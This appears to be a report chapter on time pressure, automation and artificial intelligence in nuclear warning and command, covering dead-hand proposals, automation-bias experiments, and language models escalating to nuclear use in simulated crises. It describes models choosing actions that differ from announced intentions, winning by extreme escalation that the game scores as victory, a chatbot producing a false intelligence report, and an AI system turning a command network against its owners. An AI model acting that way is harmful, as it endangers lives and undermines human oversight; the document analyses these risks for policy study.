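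The proposal drew harsh replies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) reported that Tom Nichols, a professor at the US Naval War College, feared that taking people out of the loop could lead to an accidental launch and an unintended war. Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, who favour a cautious use of artificial intelligence in nuclear command, objected to the vagueness of the proposal, but also to critics who simply called it crazy.

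Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, responded with a more specific design. After an election, the president would work through a wide range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the processing of warnings and remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, which the president could switch on during a crisis after telling the adversary, the system would match the attack to one of the chosen responses and authorise that response itself. They ruled out general artificial intelligence. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and any disagreement would go to a person.

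The manual mode is attractive because presidents do not take part in the regular exercises and would face the decision without practice. The automatic mode is much harder to defend. It would respond to incoming weapons, whereas Perimeter waits for explosions, so it would amount to launch on warning with no president involved at the time. This would give up the main safety argument for a dead hand. Petrov's case is also a stronger objection to this design than to Perimeter. An article in War on the Rocks points out that automated systems often lack the understanding of context he used to reject a false warning.

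Requiring the algorithms to agree would catch some errors, but not those they shared, such as a false signal that all of them had learned to accept. It would also settle clear cases automatically and leave doubtful ones to a person, who would then have less time to decide. Faster software would not help against a missile that no sensor had detected. Stronger survivable forces would deal with that threat better. Lowther and McGiffin object that this option means accepting many American deaths in a first strike, but an automatic launch would not stop warheads already in flight either.

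### Whether automation makes threats more believable

An automated threat might deter better because a computer would carry it out even though doing so would be suicidal. An aggressor could use the same logic. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain, reported first in *Out of the Loop* (2025) and then in a journal as *Delegating Destruction* (2026).

Respondents read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other, artificial intelligence would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's action. Each member of the public judged one version, and the members of Parliament (MPs) judged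 both in random order. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from those about the threat under Putin's control.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
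| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower (20% strongly opposed to defying it, against 10.9%) | No significant difference | 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The first survey stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later two omitted that sentence because a real system might include an override.

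Automation made the MPs more willing to back down without making the threat more believable to them, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought backing down to a machine was easier to justify, but they did not test either explanation. The effect was also small. Nine percentage points is a net change of about ten MPs, and the average answer moved by only 0.18 on the full seven-point scale.

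Respondents had no real cities at risk and no advisers or allies to consult, and few MPs would have any direct part in such a decision. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was switched on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove this, because it would be unlikely to show an enemy its source code, and that it would have reason to bluff. An enemy that suspected a bluff might ignore the threat and trigger a real system.

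The surveys tested a threat meant to protect a conquest, so they provide little evidence on whether an American dead hand would deter a nuclear attack on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz want NATO countries to avoid automated launch. They recommend that states that fear decapitation strengthen their forces for retaliating after an attack, which was the first alternative that Lowther and McGiffin listed in 2019.

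## Human and machine judgement under deadlines

Even the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would refer doubtful cases to a person. Most designs for nuclear warning keep a person to judge such cases, but that person is a safeguard only if they can recognise a mistake in the minutes that remain.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that people could always understand a machine's actions in time to correct them. He founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), he developed cybernetics through wartime work on anti-aircraft predictors, which calculated where a gun should aim. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did. But if understanding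 took longer than the machine's task, criticism would come too late to matter, just as a driver may brake only after hitting the wall.

A person who can stop the machine also has to know when to stop it. Wiener compared the lack of such information to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may be sound but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand. Similarly, the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado could have refused to fire, but had little information of its own.

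Wiener thought learning machines might one day help decide when to push the button in a nuclear war, and that simpler automatic devices probably already played a part. A learning machine could not practise on real nuclear wars, so its designers would have to train it on war games. If the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country. Since nobody could correct it in time, its designers had to be sure of its purpose before they switched it on.

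The argument about speed applies best to weapons that fire automatically, such as missile-defence interceptors. It is weaker for missile warning, where the missile's flight time sets the deadline and a slower computer would only leave people with less time. The argument about information applies to both.

### Believing a false alarm and dismissing a real one

A person checking a computer's warning can accept a false one or dismiss a real one. Automation bias leads to the first mistake. The second can come from *algorithm aversion*, a preference for one's own judgement even when there is good reason to think the computer is more reliable. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) also use "automation bias" for overlooking a danger because the computer has raised no alarm. They treat the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, because its crew acted against correct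 information from the Aegis system.

Reliable equipment makes people more likely to accept a false warning. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Repeated false alarms can have the opposite effect, which is why Harold Brown worried in 1980 that officers might ignore a real attack.

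A heavy workload or a short deadline should increase reliance on the computer, because checking its answer takes time. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did not retest this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* because they considered it firmly established by earlier research. But the Vincennes crew, also short of time, trusted its own fears over the computer's figures. A deadline may push people towards whichever answer they already find most believable.

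A rough calculation shows how much automation bias can weaken a human check. Suppose an officer catches nine in ten false alarms when studying the evidence, but accepts the computer's warning without studying it 70 per cent of the time. The officer then passes on all of that 70 per cent and a tenth of the rest, or 73 per cent of false alarms. Three such officers in a row, acting independently, would pass on 39 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent if they always studied the evidence.

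### Experiments on trusting a computer's advice

A researcher could measure how a deadline affects judgement by giving two randomly chosen groups the same real and false warnings and allowing one group much more time. The experiments closest to military warning have not done this, though they show other factors that affect people's decisions.

*AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes an experiment that put 113 people in a position like Petrov's. They had one minute and 45 seconds for each of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators, estimated the risk of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. Some also received advice from what they believed was an artificial intelligence trained on military data. In the last crisis the indicators did not look very threatening, but the advice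 gave a 67 per cent chance of a launch and recommended a strike.

The table shows how many people launched in that last crisis. The head counts are worked out from the published percentages and the total.

| Experience in the first four crises | Launched in the last crisis | People |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| An adviser that was reliable every time | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| An adviser that made one obvious mistake | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

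Four accurate machine forecasts made participants in the experiment more than three times as likely to start a nuclear war against the evidence in front of them. Seeing the machine make one mistake removed the effect, so showing operators how their equipment fails may help. But the experiment ended with a false warning, so it could not show whether participants who had seen the mistake would also have dismissed a true one. Some of the effect may be ordinary deference to advice, because no group received the same advice from a human expert. The results also cannot show how much the time limit mattered, because everyone had 105 seconds.

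Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger study, with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Respondents identified aircraft with advice from either a person or an algorithm. Those who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was supposed to be.

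The public does not operate warning systems, so Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets identified the aircraft, saw the algorithm's advice and could then change their answers. Compared with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, they were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm.

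Military training is a plausible explanation, though Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets also answered at least about two years after the public, and many people became familiar with artificial intelligence in that time. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The task was far less stressful than a nuclear alarm, since it was part of a survey that took a median of 12 minutes and had no consequences.

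### Playing the president in virtual reality

Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt tried to reproduce some of the stress of a nuclear launch decision in a simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, they collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021. Each participant wore a headset, played the president and was told that missiles appeared to be on their way. Advisers offered three options, and the participant had to choose before the attack destroyed the American land-based missiles. Descriptions of the time available range from seven to fifteen minutes, probably because the time is measured from different points.

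In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, Riles reports that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when they knew the warning was uncertain or might be false. Kütt had earlier described an even stronger tendency, saying in a Guardian report republished as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* that most people so far had chosen to escalate and "only very few decided not to respond". The two accounts may cover different groups of participants.

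Weiner and Kütt wrote in a seminar announcement for Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security that their results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike. According to Riles, Weiner thinks that people in a crisis fall back on familiar language and habits, and protect military assets rather than lives.

The simulation shows that many people, including some who work on policy, will launch on an uncertain warning. Because every participant faced a deadline, it does not show whether time pressure caused them to launch. The disarmament group Global Zero, which helped design and pay for the simulation, campaigns to end launch on warning (Global Zero, *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*). Other researchers can check for any bias this introduced by reading transcripts of the sessions and interviews,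 which Weiner and Kütt deposited for release in December 2025 (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025).

The options offered may explain some of the launches. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a later survey in which Weiner gave some people an explicit option not to launch. More of them declined to launch, and those who switched came from the group that would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest casualties. People could presumably have refused without such an option, but they did not think of it or did not think it was allowed. Weiner wants advisers to show the president a "don't launch" option as prominently as the others, which would take only seconds.

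*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found a similar weakness among 2,957 Americans who faced no simulated countdown. They read about an imaginary ground war with Iran and chose between continuing it and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. Later they could choose from all three options. The same smaller strike gained support when it appeared beside the larger one. More time would not necessarily correct this kind of mistake, so a president with an hour to decide could still choose badly if the list of options were poorly designed.

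### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate new text, and researchers can run them through the same crisis repeatedly. The undergraduate thesis tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two now-obsolete OpenAI models, ten times each per condition. Without an adviser, neither model launched in the last crisis. With the reliable adviser, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. GPT-3.5 attributed five of its nine launches to the indicators without mentioning the adviser. A second model would therefore have been a poor check on the first, and anyone reading the second model's explanations could have mistaken a copied error for independent agreement.

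In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) summarises two other early studies, both from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was described.

For his own study, Payne, of King's College London, had three models play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since superseded all three. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which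 scored 1,000 on a scale hidden from the models. The first use of tactical nuclear weapons scored 450.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had an explicit deadline, and a side that was losing when it arrived lost for good. The same model can therefore be compared with and without a deadline. The wins below exclude the three games in which a model played against itself.

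| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, with a deadline | Highest escalation in a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | Median rose from 175 to 900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | Median stayed at about 850 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | Varied widely |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated about as far in both kinds of game but won far less often with a deadline, partly because it misjudged GPT-5.2. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and predicted nothing worse than a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

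GPT-5.2 played only twelve games and won six. If those wins had fallen at random among the twelve, it would have lost all four open-ended games about one time in 33. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though less unlikely because any of the three models could have stood out this way.

A more serious problem is that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. GPT-5.2's open-ended games were mostly about a rising power or a threatened alliance, while some of its games with a deadline were about regime survival or fear of a first strike. Those stakes could increase nuclear use even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario, but thinks time was the main cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test and fairly easy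 to do.

His deadlines also counted turns rather than seconds. The models went through the same reasoning steps in every turn of every game, so GPT-5.2 had no less opportunity to think under a deadline, but waiting would mean certain defeat. A president who must fire the land-based missiles or lose them is in a similar position. The result suggests that a deadline can make extreme action more attractive even to a decision-maker who is not rushed. The study does not test whether a model reasons worse when it has less time to compute.

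GPT-5.2 won more often when games had a deadline, but it did so by going much further towards nuclear war, and the game counted the result as a victory. The extra wins therefore don't show better judgement. This is close to what Wiener feared from machines that learn strategy from war games. None of the three models chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing.

In the thirteenth turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "time pressure" might bias its assessment towards the worst case, but six turns later it still chose a large nuclear campaign. A rule that simulated accidents by sometimes replacing a model's action with a more extreme one then turned this into all-out war.

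The same rule caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out attack, while Gemini 3 Flash chose one deliberately. The critical essay *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that one of the study's charts counts these accidents together with the models' choices. The objection is fair, although Payne's text does separate the two. Accidents may also have inflated the figures for lower levels of escalation.

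Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's usual restraint came from training in which people rated its answers and rewarded harmless ones, though he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the training made the model slower to escalate but did not forbid escalation. Whatever the cause, anyone who had tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought it much more cautious than it was in games with deadlines. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control. Any test of this kind should also vary the time limit.

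Testing people and AI models separately does not show how they affect each other. The European Leadership Network (2026) held a workshop at which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers went through a simulated nuclear crisis in which AI supplied some of the information. It collected their reflections on how ambiguity, group dynamics and the AI's outputs shaped their judgement. These reflections can suggest what to test, but they cannot measure how often a person and an AI together would make the wrong decision.

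### What the extra minutes are for

None of these experiments supports the claim that people or machines decide better when rushed. They also provide little evidence of how much worse rushed decisions are, because none compared the same decision-maker on the same problem with more and less time.

In nuclear warning, the main benefit of waiting is often that more evidence arrives. Ground radars can confirm a satellite alarm or almost rule it out, but in Blair's timeline they do not detect the missiles until at least the tenth minute. Even a calm, well-trained president who has to decide in the ninth minute must do so without this evidence.

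A computer deciding in the ninth minute would not have the radar's report either. Faster processing could get that report to the president a little sooner, but the radar still could not detect the missiles until they rose above its horizon.

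## Artificial intelligence in warning and command

Faster computers cannot let a radar detect missiles below the horizon, but they can shorten much of the other work. The argument that justified SAGE is therefore being made again for artificial intelligence (AI), in two versions. In nuclear warning, the missile's flight time sets the deadline, so extra speed helps only until the work fits within that time. In a conventional war, each side tries to act before the other, so there is always a reason to be faster.

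*Agentic Warfare*, a paper by Scale AI, which sells AI, makes the second argument. It compares the advantage of speed to playing chess with three moves for each of the opponent's. But a president facing a missile warning has only one major decision to make, and gains nothing by making it earlier than the missile's flight time requires.

AI could do four quite different jobs in warning and command, and its mistakes would have different consequences in each.

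| What the AI does | What it could speed up | What a mistake could cause | Who could catch the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters sensor data | Separating missiles from everything else | A false alarm, or a launch that nobody notices | Warning staff, if they still see the original data |
| Advises | Assessing a threat and preparing options | A decision based on a wrong picture | The person receiving the advice |
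| Directs conventional forces | Finding targets and assigning weapons | An attack on the wrong target, and perhaps a wider war | Commanders, if they have time to check |
| Orders a nuclear launch | The decision itself | A nuclear war | Nobody, unless the design includes a veto |

No government is known to have let AI order a nuclear launch, though Lowther and McGiffin have proposed it for the United States. Work on using AI for the other three jobs is under way.

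### What the United States, China and Russia are doing

In 2025, US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, included a separate section on AI in nuclear command in its annual statement to Congress for the first time. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, called AI "central" to modernising the command system, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. He wanted AI to process data, share information with allies and support decisions, and he said humans would keep the final decision on nuclear use.

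Scharre and Depp argued in a 2024 article that AI in the nuclear chain of command offered opportunities as well as risks. Returning to that article in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they write that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, such as using AI in the cybersecurity of nuclear command, but the department is mostly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

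Both accounts can be right. Cotton was describing the long modernisation of a network that some estimate to contain more than 200 separate systems. Many date from the Cold War, and the military has to keep the network running while it replaces them.

A few projects deal directly with warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify probable missiles by their speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was planning software to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

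Other nuclear uses of AI are further from any launch decision. The Air Force wants AI to help maintain its Minuteman missiles, a job complicated by 60 disconnected computer systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the government's nuclear weapons agency or its laboratories to test their models. Saltini and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is already entering nuclear command, but the evidence is weak because the laboratories design weapons and do not operate the command system.

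AI built for conventional war may reach nuclear command sooner. Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan for linking its sensors and forces, relies on AI to organise and analyse incoming information. One of the plan's five priorities is to integrate nuclear command, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Most nuclear command equipment also serves conventional missions.

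Work on AI for conventional forces is moving quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy for an "AI-first" force. In May eight companies agreed to put their most advanced AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making", according to a Pentagon statement quoted in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). Around the start of October, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI.

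The best official evidence on China is what its military has asked suppliers to build. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024 to identify the military's priorities in command, surveillance and targeting. RAND (2026) also describes a focus on "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. American intelligence agencies see a national strategy to overtake the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model*.

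The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) writes that AI already enhances Chinese command and surveillance. Two experts interviewed for Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) said that no public information suggested China had integrated AI into its military in any way. Requests to suppliers show intentions rather than use, but given SIPRI's account, the experts' statement is probably too strong. None of these sources shows AI in China's nuclear warning system. Saltini and colleagues think China could introduce new technology there quickly because it has less old equipment to work around.

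There is much less public evidence about Russia. One expert interviewed by Euronews called the AI of Russia and other American opponents "even less sophisticated" than China's, but this is only an outsider's impression. Less sophisticated AI would not stop Russia from automating more of its nuclear command, since the Soviet Union built Perimeter with 1980s technology.

### How much time and certainty AI could add

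Agahi explains that AI might help because satellites and radars may produce more data in a crisis than analysts can process in time. Software could sort the data, compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of earlier launches, and detect when a sensor is behaving oddly. Leaders would then have more time and face fewer false alarms.

AI would save only a modest amount of time. In Blair's timeline, the American warning teams spend three minutes on their assessment. If AI did this instantly, the president could begin to decide in the seventh minute instead of the tenth. But the three extra minutes would all come before the ground radars could confirm the attack. Getting the president on the line immediately would save five minutes without any AI.

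Reducing false alarms would be worth more. In the earlier illustration, the satellites raised about 500 serious false alarms for every real attack. Suppose an AI filter removed nine in ten of the false alarms but also one in a hundred real ones. Serious false alarms would fall from nearly two a year to one every five and a half years, giving people far fewer chances to make a terrible mistake. But 98 per cent of the alarms that passed the filter would still be false. Officers who had seen only one alarm in five years, from equipment known for its accuracy, might find it hard to believe that the alarm was probably false.

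AI could also produce more warnings than people can assess. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation imagines Petrov facing dozens of simultaneous alerts, each marked as high confidence. In the actual incident, he doubted the warning partly because the system reported only five missiles.

A radar's agreement with a satellite is strong evidence only if no single fault can mislead both, and an AI model that interprets data from both could introduce such a fault. The president might therefore learn more from two separate reports than from one combined report, even if the combined report is usually more accurate. Designers could provide both by having AI combine the data for analysts while each sensor still reports directly to the command posts.

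### Training for an attack that has never happened

Machine-learning software learns from examples. Countries have recorded many missile tests and satellite launches, so engineers can train software to recognise a launch, but nobody has a recording of a nuclear missile attack. Agahi writes that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether one is a threat.

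Engineers would have to make up for the missing training data with simulated attacks. A model trained on them might well have classified NORAD's test data of November 1979 as a real attack with great confidence, because it had been trained to detect exactly that kind of data. To reject the test data as the officers did, the model would have had to receive the live sensor data separately, and its designers would have had to prepare it for a contradiction between the two.

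Other false alarms had causes that nobody had seen before. Software trained on the smaller rockets that Norway had launched from Andøya would have had no example of the one that alarmed Russia in 1995. A well-designed system might report that it did not recognise the rocket, which would be more useful than a forced choice between "missile" and "harmless". Petrov reasoned from his understanding of war, which no archive of sensor readings contains.

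Operating experience can show that a warning system rarely raises false alarms, but this takes decades. A system that averages one false alarm every ten years has a 5 per cent chance of running for thirty years without any, so a government would need about that long without a false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was lower. Replaying old sensor data would speed up the testing, though each new satellite or software update makes the old data less representative. Even a record with no false alarms would not show that the system could recognise a real attack.

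An enemy would also try to create unfamiliar cases. If software judges objects by speed, shape and altitude, an enemy who learned its rules could build a decoy that it mistakes for a missile or a missile that it fails to recognise. Human analysts can be fooled too, but they are less likely to share the same weakness than identical copies of a program. An enemy could also practise on commercial models related to those the Pentagon uses. Chinese military researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems, according to Baptista (2026) in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*.

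Fast automated responses become more dangerous when both sides use them. Suppose each side answers the other's last move with one 20 per cent stronger. After ten such steps, the latest move is about six times as strong as the first. Leaders have ten hours to notice and stop the escalation if officers take an hour over each step, but only ten minutes if machines take a minute. If each response were 20 per cent weaker instead, the moves would fade to about a tenth of the first one's strength, and machines would end the crisis sooner. The danger therefore depends largely on whether the systems tend to escalate, and the crisis simulations with language models are not reassuring.

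AI can make a country more willing to launch early even if that country uses no AI in its own nuclear command. SIPRI reports that Chinese experts worry AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. It might do so by helping an enemy find hidden missile launchers. A country that had expected to lose a tenth of its power to retaliate if it waited might then expect to lose half. Under the rule for launching early, it would need to be only 67 per cent sure that an attack was real, instead of 91 per cent.

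### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, relying on four anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to their request for comment. Other news organisations' accounts, such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeat CNN's reporting and do not confirm it independently.

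Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Officials found the mistake when they examined the underlying intelligence. By then, aircraft were in the air and, according to two sources, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

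One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but China might have responded to a boarding only with protests. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a boarding would at least have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

People were in the loop throughout, but the report's familiar format gave them little reason to suspect that a chatbot had produced its main claim. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, discussed the case with Keating (2026) for *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

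The officers also had much more time than a missile warning would have given them, since a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers less than eight nautical miles in half an hour. They found the error by going back to the original data, as NORAD's staff had done in 1979 and 1980, but only after the aircraft had taken off. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military had no common rules for catching them.

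Faster targeting can also spread older mistakes. On 28 February, the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Keating, American forces struck 1,000 targets that day with the help of Maven, an AI system for targeting and command, and outdated data probably caused the strike on the school. Investigators found that someone had missed an analyst's note and that some of the military's systems did not exchange data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Palantir, which supplies Maven, has since changed the system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

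Neither case involved nuclear forces, but leaders would judge a missile warning partly by what else they had heard that day. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI inside or outside nuclear command systems may give leaders false confidence in their information. On the earlier illustrative figures, an AI error that convinced leaders they were in a crisis could make the next false satellite alarm seem about eighty times as likely to be real.

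### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A developer's rules can limit what commanders do with its AI, and in 2026 the Pentagon fought Anthropic over who should set those limits. Anthropic's model, Claude, was part of Maven, according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic would let Claude support American military operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that kill without human involvement. The Pentagon demanded to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk", and a $200 million contract collapsed.

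On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the label. She called the government's actions "unlawful retaliation" against the company (quoted in CDR Salamander, 2026, *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*). She also wrote that the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers. Her ruling restricted how the government may punish a company that refuses, but did not settle whether a supplier should decide how the military uses its product.

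The Pentagon reasonably worries that software might refuse an order in battle, and nobody elected Anthropic to make military policy. But "lawful" is a loose limit on technology developing faster than the law, and a developer may know better than its customer what a model cannot do reliably. Both sides have good reason to agree on the limits in advance, because they could not negotiate while missiles were on their way.

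Anthropic's limits only weakly restrained the Pentagon, which could use other suppliers. By September the Pentagon had moved 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from the company, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). The eight companies that signed agreements in May had accepted "lawful operational use".

### When AI replaces the officers in between

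The old argument about central control has also returned. SAGE concentrated information about the battle in a few buildings that an enemy could destroy. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that AI could concentrate control of the forces themselves in a few places that someone could take over.

Militaries turn a broad order into many narrow ones as it passes down the ranks. An order to capture an island becomes a course for each ship and a target for each gun. Officers nearly always obey, but they can question an order that does not fit what they see, delay a reckless one or refuse one that is clearly illegal. A bad order from the top therefore does not automatically spread through the whole force.

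Torges expects AI to remove this protection gradually, starting at the bottom. One pilot can already direct several drones, which replace other pilots who might have hesitated. A lead drone could then divide a task among a swarm, and further AI systems could direct the lead drones. In the extreme case, a single person would command a network that carried out every order. A hacker who captured the top of the network, a leader planning a coup, or an AI system pursuing goals its makers never intended could turn the whole force against its owner.

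A rough calculation shows what the officers contribute. Suppose an order must pass through 20 officers, any of whom can stop it by refusing, and each would refuse 10 per cent of wrongful orders and 1 per cent of proper ones.

| Officers remaining in the chain | Chance that a wrongful order gets through | Chance that a proper order gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

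The figures exaggerate how much protection the officers provide, because officers influence one another and a commander can replace someone who refuses. But the figures show why commanders would find obedient machines attractive even if the machines were no faster. The *always/never* problem recurs here, because removing the officers makes both proper and wrongful orders more likely to be carried out.

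Nuclear states have faced a similar concentration of power, and Torges divides their safeguards into three kinds. The nuclear examples in the table come from systems described earlier.

| Safeguard | What it requires | Nuclear example | Effect on the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | The force acts only on genuine orders | Codes that authenticate a launch order | Protects the commander's control |
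| Containment | No one part can reach too much of the force, and the parts do not all share a weakness | Each submarine crew can fire only its own missiles | Protects the commander's control |
| Soundness of command | A second party must agree, or subordinates may refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality | Officers must refuse an illegal launch order | Limits the commander |

Torges thinks commanders have good reasons to adopt integrity of command and containment, which protect them from hackers and faulty AI. Commanders usually have to agree to soundness of command as well, though it protects everyone else from them. The American nuclear system fits this pattern, because it has elaborate ways to confirm that an order came from the president but requires no second vote on whether the order is wise.

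Commanders may neglect the other safeguards too, as they have neglected safeguards in the past. The Minuteman code of eight zeros defeated the purpose of a lock meant to guarantee that orders were genuine, and the Air Force gave up separate sites for SAGE's computers partly to save money. Commanders tend to accept a safeguard when they fear the enemy or their own subordinates more than they fear delay and expense.

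AI could be designed to refuse illegal orders, which would replace part of the safeguard the officers had provided. But if every machine ran the same model, thousands of refusals would amount to a single judgement. An enemy who tricked the model into treating a proper order as illegal could stop the whole force, and a leader who removed the model's rule against obeying illegal orders would remove it from every machine.

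Getting a second person's consent, the other form of soundness, takes time, as it does with nuclear weapons. But the delay would matter little if the rule required consent only once, before a leader commits a large autonomous force, because leaders rarely have to make that decision within minutes.

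## Rules that require a human decision

Governments usually respond to fears about AI in nuclear command by promising that a human will stay in control. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have done so in some form. None of these promises is a treaty, most are a sentence long, and they cover different parts of the process leading to a launch.

### From Biden and Xi to Trump and Xi

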